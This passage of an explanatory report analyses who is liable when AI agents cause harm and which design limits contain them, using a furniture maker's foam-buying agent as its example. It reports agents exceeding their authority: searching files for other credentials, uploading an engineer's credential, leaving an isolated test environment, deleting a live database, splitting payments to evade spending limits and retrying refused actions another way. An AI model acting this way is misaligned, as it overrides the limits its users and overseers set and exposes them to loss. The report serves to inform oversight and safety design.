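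Such duties are rare. Schools, prisons and care homes may owe them, and an employer owes its staff a safe system of work. An upholsterer burned by the foam in the workshop could therefore rely on one, but the customer who bought the chair probably could not. Treating the agent as the maker's employee would only give the customer a second claim against the maker, which she can already sue. The maker could recover its 48,000 euros this way only if a court treated the builder as the agent's employer, and it would still have to overcome the restrictions on claims for pure economic loss.

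### The agent as a representative

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers and company directors. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse what can go wrong between a user and an AI agent. Its running example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months with a $100,000 investment.

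The user knows less than the agent about how the money is being made, and may not be able to judge afterwards whether the agent's methods were honest. Agency law therefore requires a human agent to tell the principal whatever the principal would want to know. The instruction also leaves the choice of products, customers and sales methods to the agent's discretion. A human agent must interpret instructions reasonably, as the principal would want, and must sometimes ask the principal. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but its supplier does, and could use the customer's confidential information to produce marketing or train new models.

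Under these duties, a human buyer who knew that the maker wanted certified foam would have had to follow that instruction and report an order that broke it. Human agents generally need their principal's consent to appoint sub-agents, except in emergencies, and are responsible to the principal for what the sub-agents do.

Kolt does not think the rules transfer easily to AI agents. Profit shares and penalties work on people because people want money, but software pursues whatever its designers trained it to pursue. AI agents also often fail because they lack competence rather than because they have bad motives. Giving an agent financial interests of its own might even create the conflicts that agency law exists to control.

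*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law, raises the more basic objection that a human agent normally serves one principal, whereas an AI agent follows rules set by the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that built a product around it and the user. When the rules conflict, the developer's instructions usually override the user's, often for good safety reasons, since an agent that obeyed only its user might break the law if told to. The threat of liability or a damaged reputation also cannot make a model more loyal.

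The paper tests the alternatives on an invented literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents offer new authors' manuscripts to publishers. It rejects treating the software as LitAI's sub-agent, because a sub-agent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests before LitAI's. The only plausible arrangement left is for LitAI itself to be the author's legal agent and take full responsibility for the software.

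This answers much of the objection, because a company can pay damages and change its software in response. The remaining difficulty is consent, because an agency relationship exists only if both sides agree to it, and suppliers usually say in their contracts that they are selling software or a service. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that providers can use their terms to cap liability and bar class actions, and that most AI services lack the outside discipline that applies to licensed professions.

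If the builder had agreed to act as the furniture maker's purchasing agent, the maker would have a strong claim for the 48,000 euros, because the builder would have bought goods against instructions and would also be responsible for the sub-agent. This rule suits the maker's own loss better than any other liability rule, but it depends on a promise that few builders have reason to make. It does little for the customer, because agency law mainly determines who was a party to the foam order, and she was not.

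### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a claimant must prove the harm and what caused it, but not that anyone was careless. IMDA's group discussed a version in which the model developer, the system provider and the deployer share liability. The victim could sue any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The law could also name one company to pay first. Alice's victims would not need to find out whether the training, the software or the prompt was at fault. The companies would still have to settle that question among themselves, but they have the records and can afford the experts.

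Lawyers who favour strict liability for agents can draw on three existing models. This is how each might apply to the foam order:

| Existing model | When the defendant is liable | The customer's burn | The maker's 48,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities, as in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) | Something dangerous escapes from land that the defendant was using in an unusual way | Probably not covered, as English courts limit the rule to harm to land and its use | Not covered |
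| Animals | The keeper has a dangerous species, or knows that a particular animal has dangerous habits | Covered by analogy only if the maker knew that its agent tended to lose instructions | Not covered, as the maker is the keeper |
| Defective products | A product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect | Covered, because the chair is a product | Not covered |

Some members of the group thought an agent acting unexpectedly resembled the burst reservoir in *Rylands*, but others hesitated to call software dangerous. The others' doubts seem right for purchasing agents, which thousands of offices can use without risk to anyone's safety, but are less convincing for an agent that a company trains to break into computers.

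Two objections to strict liability have more weight. A harmful agent can affect an unlimited number of people, so a company may be unable to estimate what strict liability would cost it and may stay out of the market. Some of the group also thought strict liability would discourage care, because it treats a company that invested in testing the same as one that did not. This second objection is overstated. Testing remains worthwhile because a company that pays for every accident saves money whenever it prevents one. Other members replied that companies release agents they know to be unpredictable. The concern about care applies more to users, who may supervise their agents less if they never pay for the agents' mistakes.

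The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping damages, or covering only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. Limiting liability by hops could produce odd results. The agent dealt with the foam supplier, the supplier with the furniture maker, and the maker with the customer. A one-hop rule might therefore exclude the customer who was burned while protecting the supplier, which lost nothing.

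The group reached no recommendation and warned against extending Singapore's product liability law without further study. Its members included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would have to pay under some of these rules, though the paper does not represent the members' institutional positions. The British Columbia Law Institute, an independent body, has also been cautious. Its committee rejected the view that strict liability is the only solution for AI, according to the institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*.

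Unlimited liability is least worrying for physical injury, which usually affects a few people, and most worrying for financial loss, which can spread from one firm to the next. The European Union's rules roughly follow this distinction.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product. Under the new Directive, software counts as a product whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

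**Defect.** A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the Directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The builder of an agent therefore cannot avoid liability just by showing that the agent's behaviour was unexpected.

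**Control after sale.** Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control: software, an update, a connected digital service or a missing security update. A manufacturer has control if it makes or approves a change, or if it can supply updates. Most agent builders can supply updates, so they will often remain responsible for how the agent behaves years later. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

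If a manufacturer integrated or approved a defective component in its finished product, both it and the component's manufacturer are liable. A language model inside an agent would be a component, so an injured person could claim the whole loss from either the model developer or the agent builder. The component's manufacturer has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by the finished product's manufacturer. Importers are also liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU, and distributors and online platforms are liable in some cases.

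**Evidence.** The disclosure that a court can order from the defendant extends only to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

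If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it was likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for the defective product itself, property used only for professional purposes, or professional data. If a personal agent deletes someone's family photographs, the Directive can cover the cost of restoring them, but it would not have covered PocketOS's booking records. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim under the Directive, though other laws may cover them.

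A manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control, unless national law excludes this defence. Agent builders may try to rely on it, but they will struggle to argue that a weakness was undiscoverable if journalists had already written about it.

The burned customer has a straightforward claim under the Directive because the chair is a product and the furniture maker manufactured it. If national law requires fire-resistant upholstery and the chair did not comply, the court must presume a defect. The foam supplier manufactured a component, but it has a good defence if it sold ordinary foam and never described it as fit for chairs.

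The customer could also argue that the purchasing agent was a defective product. The agent is not a component of the chair, so she would have to show that people are entitled to expect physical safety from purchasing software and that the agent's failure caused her burn. A court might well reject both points. If it accepted them, the builder could not reduce what it owed her by pointing out that the maker should have checked the foam.

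The furniture maker cannot recover its 48,000 euros under the Directive because it is a company, its loss is purely financial, and it bought the foam for business use. The AI Liability Directive might have eased its burden of proof against the builder, but only where national law already allowed such a claim. French law compensates pure economic loss more readily than German law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft law in September 2025 to replace the country's 1989 Product Liability Act. The deadline matters to claimants because a directive alone does not allow one private party to sue another. If a country misses the deadline, the customer would have to rely on the old statute, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or try to claim compensation from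 the state for the delay.

The United Kingdom has kept the older approach. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports the Taskforce's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into physical products such as robots, but probably not software on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this. The customer's claim over the chair would succeed either way.

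In American law, what a claimant must prove also depends on whether a defect is classified as one of manufacturing or design. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which comes close to proving fault. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants, but a developer that used the data it meant to use can reply that the model turned out as designed.

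### A legal status for the agent

All these rules require a person or company that the claimant can sue. Some scholars would give the agent a legal status so that the claimant could sue the agent, or an entity created for it. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* reports that in 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. It also notes that several American states have introduced bills to rule out personhood for AI.

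Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates two reasons for granting personhood. Corporations have it because it is useful, making them easier to hold accountable and deal with, while human beings have it because of their moral worth and autonomy. Chesterman finds neither reason sufficient for AI so far.

Arbel and colleagues justify their proposed "A-corp" by its usefulness. It would be a registered entity with human owners that can hold property, make contracts and be sued, while AI agents run its business. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues for the A-corp on the ground that, although scholars disagree about whether users or developers should be liable and under what standard, any answer requires somebody to identify the agent first. Arbel and colleagues would require agents that take economically significant actions to present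 an A-corp's credentials, and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's plan because nobody can hold an AI agent accountable when it has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. An A-corp would partly meet this objection because it would have money, but its owners might not give it enough to cover the harm it causes. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a man had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one cab injured a pedestrian, New York's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable on the facts the pedestrian had alleged. An owner could divide agents among A-corps in the same way, and far more cheaply.

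The economist Shruti Rajagopalan considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. In the abstract of her article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, punish and replace. Her examples include Roman associations, modern corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. New Zealand's Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017, and two human representatives speak for it. An AI agent reverses this arrangement because it acts without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human behind it.

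Rajagopalan tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on three situations: one firm builds and uses the agent, the developer and deployer are different but known, or nobody can identify either. All five doctrines fail in the third situation because there is no responsible person to sue. Making the agent a legal person would give claimants a defendant to name, but would not provide a representative, any money or a way to stop the agent. Rajagopalan would instead combine rules from aviation, shipping, drones, driverless cars and trucking, so that someone has to register each agent and show that they can pay for any harm it causes, and the agent's operation can be suspended.

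Rajagopalan and the supporters of the A-corp both want a register, a human who answers for the agent and money to pay claims, so they disagree less than their language suggests. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes registration. His higher tier, as described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would record an agent's function, deployer and permissions and give deployers legal protection in return. The weakness of all these schemes is that people who want to hide their agents will not register them. Their success therefore depends largely on whether banks and websites turn away unregistered agents.

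Giving the agent legal status would change little in the foam case, where every company is known. The customer would still sue the maker over the chair. If the maker had placed its purchasing agent in an A-corp and funded it with 20,000 euros, the maker could claim its loss from the A-corp but would only recover its own money. Legal status would help the maker only if the builder had funded the A-corp.

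### What insurance can and cannot do

A court judgment is worth little against a company that cannot pay, so lawmakers can require companies to carry insurance. American trucking companies that carry ordinary freight across state lines must generally show that they can pay at least $750,000 for an accident. A similar rule would deal with the underfunded A-corp if the minimum were high enough.

Liability insurance generally pays only if the policyholder is legally liable, so it does not determine who is responsible. If everyone in Alice's case took reasonable care, the companies' liability insurers would owe the victims nothing. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own loss, so the furniture maker could in principle insure itself against mistaken purchases by its agent and recover without proving that anyone was at fault. An ordinary crime policy would not be enough, because the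 supplier stole nothing. An insurer that paid would usually take over the maker's claim against the builder, subject to the liability limits in the builder's contract.

Insurers depend on losses being largely independent, but many agents share a model and so can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 furniture makers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing 48,000 euros. It will pay an average of 480,000 euros a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed a million. If every loss comes from the same flaw in the shared model, the average is unchanged, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 48 million euros in the other. It must hold far more capital in the second case, so it will charge higher premiums or refuse cover.

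Some insurers have become more cautious about AI, while others see a chance to sell cover for it. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered them clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The furniture maker should check whether its existing policy still covers the burned customer's claim. An AI agent ordered the chair's foam, so a broadly worded exclusion might apply.

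Insurance can also give a company less reason to prevent its agent's mistakes, because the company no longer pays for them. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder and by charging less to companies that take precautions. To set those prices for AI agents, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses and which precautions work, but they have few past claims to learn from.

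## Design choices that limit what an agent can do

An insurer that charges less for a safer agent has to check that the agent is safer, and a spending limit or an expiring password is easier to check than a model's judgement. Such limits also give a court evidence of what a person decided the agent could do. If a limit is missing, the claimant can point to a precaution that the builder or deployer left out.

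### Separate scales for autonomy and agency

Interface's five-level scale combines how freely an agent acts with how much it can affect. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate the two. They rate autonomy by what the human does, and agency by what information the agent can see and what changes it can make. "Agency" in this sense is close in meaning to "reach" and unrelated to the law of agency.

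| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | Agency: what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands each sub-task | Works only with the text it receives |
| 2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Uses safe local tools |
| 3 | Confirms the direction of the agent's plan | Reads outside sources but changes nothing |
| 4 | Approves consequential actions | Makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
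| 5 | Watches and can intervene | Makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

An agent's autonomy and agency levels can differ. A program that watches foam prices day and night and reports them would have autonomy level 5 but agency level 3. The furniture maker's purchasing agent had level 5 on both, which Safin and Balta consider the hardest combination to deploy. They argue that when people correct fewer of an agent's errors, its builder has to reduce what the agent can do.

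Six design choices can move an agent along the scales of autonomy and agency. Three change autonomy. A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. Under escalation, the agent stops and asks a person when it is unsure. Delegation raises autonomy by giving a person's sub-task to another agent. The other three change agency. Tool provisioning adds or removes tools, tool fencing narrows the targets or values that a tool accepts, and write staging holds a change as a draft until someone commits it.

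In one of Safin and Balta's two worked examples, a public body uses agents to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. At first, an expert approved each email. As sorting became more accurate, the builders dropped this checkpoint and sent only doubtful items to an expert. Safin and Balta class the emails as reversible because the recipient can correct a mistake. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for companies that use agents, lists sending communications among irreversible actions. IMDA's view is safer where a message contains personal data, because a recipient who forwards a misdirected email to the right department has still seen the data.

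Safin and Balta offer the scales as a way to reason about a design, but they have not measured how much autonomy is safe at each level of agency.

### A rule in code and a rule in a prompt

The furniture maker's rule about certified foam was a sentence in the model's input. Such a sentence makes a forbidden order less likely, but the model can give it too little weight, or compaction can remove it from later input. Tool fencing puts the rule in the ordering tool's code. The model can still output an order for uncertified foam, but the tool rejects every such order before it reaches the supplier.

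Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined twelve open-source projects, partly to see which limits the code enforced. Four were AI companions, which people treat as friends or partners. Four were assistants, one was both, and three were components for other systems. The researchers read the code, prompts, settings and documentation, and recorded how each project handled memory, identity, contact with the user, background activity and outside actions. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions.

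The projects differ in how they hold back unwanted messages. The assistant Sentient uses code to block notifications during quiet hours. GAIA, another assistant, relies on a prompt instructing the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, so a refusal holds only as long as the model follows that instruction. The add-on dylan-heartbeat sends the model's output to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for silence.

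Users cannot tell from the conversation which arrangement applies, but a court that can read the code could, and it would then know which decision to examine for carelessness. For Sentient, it would examine the condition the developers wrote into the check. For GAIA, it would examine the developers' choice to rely on an instruction, and for dylan-heartbeat, its developers' choice to send by default.

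Some users enforced a limit only after something went wrong. One interviewee restricted her companion to reading files after it modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection.

Feng and colleagues did not run the systems, so they show where the limits are but not how often models ignore limits written in prompts. They also could not inspect commercial products, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, finds a similar weakness in them. These products mostly rely on the user's approval or on a second model that reviews actions, despite extensive research on fixed enforcement. The interviewees were all women from one social media platform, nearly all in romantic relationships with their agents, and a company's purchasing staff may behave differently.

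Code, however, enforces only what somebody thought to write. A rule against uncertified foam does not cover uncertified fabric, but the instruction "buy nothing that could make our chairs unsafe" might. Builders should therefore put a limit into code if they can state it precisely, and use prompts for the rest. IMDA's May 2026 update moves in this direction. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it adds guidance on choosing between rule-based controls and those that depend on a model or a prompt.

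### Narrow and expiring credentials

PocketOS lost its database because a credential for managing web domains could also delete data. A credential limited to managing domains would have prevented this. An expiry date addresses the separate risk that an agent keeps its access after its task has ended or after everyone has forgotten about it.

A narrow credential also helps settle what the deployer authorised. If a supplier's portal shows that the furniture maker's agent may order only upholstery materials, the supplier can hardly say it reasonably believed the agent could buy a van. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, and never more access than the person authorising it has.

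The drawback of these limits is mostly administrative. Someone has to set up and renew each permission, and an agent may stop overnight because a password expired. Many services do not offer narrow credentials. IMDA adds that current systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates sub-agents.

A narrow credential also fails to limit an agent that can find a broader one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes one incident in which the company's own coding agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, and another in which it uploaded an engineer's credential to an internal computing cluster. The deployer therefore has to remove stray credentials as well as issue narrow ones. Even then, an agent with a credential for ordering foam can place bad foam orders.

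### Spending and volume limits

A limit of 2,000 euros per order would have stopped the 48,000-euro payment, unless the agent had split it into 24 smaller ones. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment always got around the per-order limit when there was no limit on the total, and never did when there was one. The total has to cover every copy of the agent and every sub-agent, or each will have its own allowance. A limit on volume, such as a maximum number of price requests per hour, would have protected the fabric wholesaler whose website the agent overloaded.

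These limits cap some losses, which makes them easier to insure and to divide in a contract. They also give a deployer evidence that it considered how much damage an error could do. But the maker will sometimes miss a bulk discount or run out of material while waiting for someone to raise the limit.

The amount spent is a poor measure of other dangers, since 400 euros' worth of foam can burn a customer as badly as 48,000 euros' worth. A payment limit also does not stop an agent from making promises. *Acting with AI* recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed by message to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

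### Separate test and live systems

A test system lets an agent make mistakes on copies of data. It also helps with proof in a negligence claim, because a builder can show what it tested, and experts can later repeat a step without risking anyone's data.

Running an agent in a test system protects the live system only if the agent cannot reach the live system from there. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment but found a credential for the live one. Anthropic reports that its agent once tried to change the structure of a live database, and warns that an agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. During OpenAI's security test in July 2026, the models left an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

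Anthropic calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, since each new ability needs configuring and any task that needs network access weakens the barrier. Isolation can also save work, because actions inside the isolated environment can be approved automatically. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this cut approval requests by 84%.

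A test system may also differ too much from the live one to expose a fault. Summer Yue attributed the loss of her instruction to compaction, which her small test inbox had never triggered. A gradual release can expose some of these faults while little is at stake. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how GovTech, a Singapore government agency, first limited its coding agents to its own employees and low-risk systems, without external tools.

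### Reversible and delayed actions

Safin and Balta point out that approval does not make an action reversible. A payment is just as hard to recover when the purchasing manager has approved it. Under write staging, the agent's action is only to prepare a draft order, and nothing leaves the company until a person or another program commits it.

If someone deletes the draft order, there is no contract to dispute and no loss to recover, so no one has to decide whose act the order was or what the supplier should have known. Railway's 48-hour period for reversing deletions works similarly.

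Delay has drawbacks, because prices change and suppliers sell out. It helps only if someone looks at the drafts before the software commits them. A company can also stage changes only in systems that support staging. The furniture maker can hold its own order for a day, but it cannot make a foreign supplier hold a delivery.

### Approval gates

An approval gate stops the software until a person agrees to the next action. Lawyers have good reason to like it because it ties the decision to a named person, which helps with attribution and with claims that depend on what somebody knew. It can also support the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, although people approve nearly every action they are asked to review.

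Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on coding tasks, a research firm replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

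The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their review to the automated check would have stopped very few more.

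Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no project of their own at risk. People protecting their own data may be more careful. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

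Other research supports the general finding, though with less extreme numbers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of requests for excessive actions, depending on how the system asked. Writing their own rules in advance did not solve the problem. In the group that did so, participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

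Requests for approval can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files, with some reports in both groups. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests, only for the agent to try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit.

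When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. They may dislike the approach rather than see a danger, but the figure suggests that they read the plans. An approval gate is therefore more likely to work if it appears rarely and describes an effect, such as "pay 1,800 euros to a new supplier", instead of displaying a command.

These results make a click weak evidence in court that the user understood and accepted a risk. They also weaken the position of a builder that relied on hundreds of such clicks, because the builder could have read that most testers missed a clearly dangerous command.

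The automated check is also a model and makes mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

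### How law could attach to these choices

Singapore's January 2026 framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself unlawful. Under the framework, companies should assess how likely an agent is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, then limit the agent's tools, its freedom and the area it can affect. They should also require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and regularly check that these approvals work. The framework leaves each company to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A court could still use the framework as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

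One example added in the May update is Dayos, a software company whose agent handles technical support requests. According to Rajah & Tann, Dayos sorts the requests into three tiers by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is. The agent resets passwords on its own, and staff audit these resets every two weeks. For moderately serious problems, it proposes a fix and waits for approval. It cannot change anyone's permissions.

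Hacker and Holweg propose a similar grading for contract law, a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to operational risk. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. The list would give more certainty than a company's own tiers, because the company could not move a listed act to a more convenient tier.

English law already reserves some decisions in a similar way. Trustees of a private trust can use their general statutory powers to let an agent manage investments, but not to let the agent decide how to distribute the trust's assets.

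Anyone drafting a list of non-delegable acts would also have to decide what happens when an agent performs one anyway. If the act is void, an innocent supplier may lose a contract it had no reason to doubt. If the act is valid and the deployer only pays a fine, the supplier keeps the contract, but the deployer remains bound by it. Upholding the act and fining the deployer seems better for ordinary sales, where the supplier cannot see how the buyer reached its decision, and voiding the act seems better for acts such as making a will.

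*Acting with AI* addresses the people who build agents. Its "Reasonable Agent Standard" would treat a developer as careful if the system has four features:

- before any high-risk action, it describes the action and obtains confirmation;
- it shows how uncertain its advice is and where the advice comes from;
- it periodically checks that its work still serves the user's goals;
- it keeps records that reveal tampering.

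In the Davos case, the developer, tool supplier or deployer could be liable if the system let the agent agree to payments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts or payments. A user who switches on an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning may recover less in damages, but this would not excuse a design that lets an agent publish false accusations about someone else.

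The standard is practical because a court can check whether a confirmation step exists without understanding how the model works. But Claude Code's permission requests are confirmation steps too, and most of the testers approved the dangerous command. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that people may get used to confirming and that nobody has tested the standard. A court could also ask what share of dangerous requests users catch, which a builder can measure by planting occasional ones in test sessions. A low share would show that the confirmation step is not a reasonable precaution on its own.

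A different approach is to make the agent itself refuse to break the law. Such an agent would not have hacked the cloud company to book Alice's class. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed these "law-following" agents in 2025. They fear that an agent loyal only to its user would commit crimes that a human employee might refuse to, and they argue that the law can impose duties on agents without giving them rights.

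It might still have bought the foam, because buying uncertified foam is usually lawful and the breach may come only when someone puts it into a chair for sale. Many legal duties also depend on facts the agent does not have, or on standards such as reasonable care that no programmer can turn into a simple check. The refusal would mostly have to come from the model's training, so it would be probabilistic, like a rule in a prompt. An overcautious agent would also refuse lawful work. Refusal seems most useful against plainly illegal acts such as fraud and hacking, which spending limits and narrow credentials may not stop.

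### Objections to relying on limits

A company can use an approval gate to shift blame as well as to prevent harm. If a purchasing manager clicks "approve" on two hundred orders a day and one of them leads to a death, the builder can say that a human authorised it. She then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Courts can resist this by asking whether she had enough time and information to refuse.

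Limits also make agents less useful. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more code changes than others, though keener users may have adopted it first. People who find the limits annoying tend to remove them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that automatically approve certain commands, and many of these rules permitted almost anything.

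A company can comply only on paper if its policy requires approval for every command but a single line in a settings file cancels the requirement. An auditor should therefore attempt a forbidden action in a test copy of the system and see whether the software blocks it. IMDA's update also suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Approving every order within two seconds, for example, would show that a manager is not reading them.

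### The foam agent rebuilt

Suppose the furniture maker starts again with a new agent that can search for materials and draft orders without supervision but doesn't have the payment credential. An ordinary purchasing program with fixed rules checks each draft, sends the order and pays.

| Limit | Where it operates | What it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Foam orders need a certificate number that matches the issuer's register | Purchasing program | The order for uncertified foam |
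| Orders go only to suppliers on an approved list | Purchasing program | The purchase from an unknown foreign supplier |
| 2,000 euros per order and 6,000 euros a week in total | Bank account reserved for these orders | The 48,000-euro payment |
| The sub-agent can search but not order | The sub-agent's credential | An order that lost an instruction in the handover |
| No unattended delivery of hazardous goods | Order form | The delivery option that led to the adhesive fire |
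| Emails use a fixed form for price enquiries | Email tool | A promise to buy made by message |
| All credentials expire every Friday | Supplier portals and email service | Weeks of activity after everyone has forgotten the agent |

The maker also tells its suppliers that only numbered purchase orders bind it. Staff test every change on a copy that has no live credentials.

The purchasing manager must approve drafts above 1,000 euros and drafts for products the maker has never bought. For each draft, she sees one line with the product, its certificate, the supplier and the price. If the maker places twenty orders a week and four meet either condition, she makes four decisions a week, while the old agent took 3,600 actions a week. The agent's agency falls from level 5 to level 4 on Safin and Balta's scales because it can only write drafts.

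The original foam order would now fail three separate checks, even if the agent had lost the instruction about certificates. This protection would also make the maker less flexible. To buy 48,000 euros' worth of certified foam at a good price, the manager would have to raise the limits herself, and the offer might expire before she did.

Some harms would remain. The agent could still waste up to 6,000 euros a week, or 18,000 euros over three weeks, on materials that meet every rule but that nobody needs. It could fail to order thread, which would leave the workshop idle and delay customers' chairs. The manager could approve a bad draft, or someone could widen the limits during a busy month and forget to restore them. A driver could leave adhesive beside a heater after an employee has signed for it.

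The customer could also still be burned. A certificate number proves that a certificate exists, but the supplier may ship different foam by mistake or to save money. The furniture maker would be liable as the chair's manufacturer, however well it had designed its purchasing agent, so someone in the workshop still has to check each delivery before cutting the foam.

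## Design choices that identify agents and preserve evidence

If the rebuilt purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's portal with the purchasing manager's password, the agent's orders look the same as hers in the portal. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that people have begun to share passwords with agents routinely. It warns that this makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, and it wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

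Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, made an early and influential case for such identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They suggested attaching an "agent card" to the identifier, describing the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator that received complaints about a fraudulent agent could then find the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues presented these measures as options that needed more research, because a more informative card is also more intrusive.

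The supplier cannot tell from an identifier what the furniture maker allowed the agent to buy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority one party passes to another.

### A signed delegation, step by step

Delegation can rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular document, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the document is changed.

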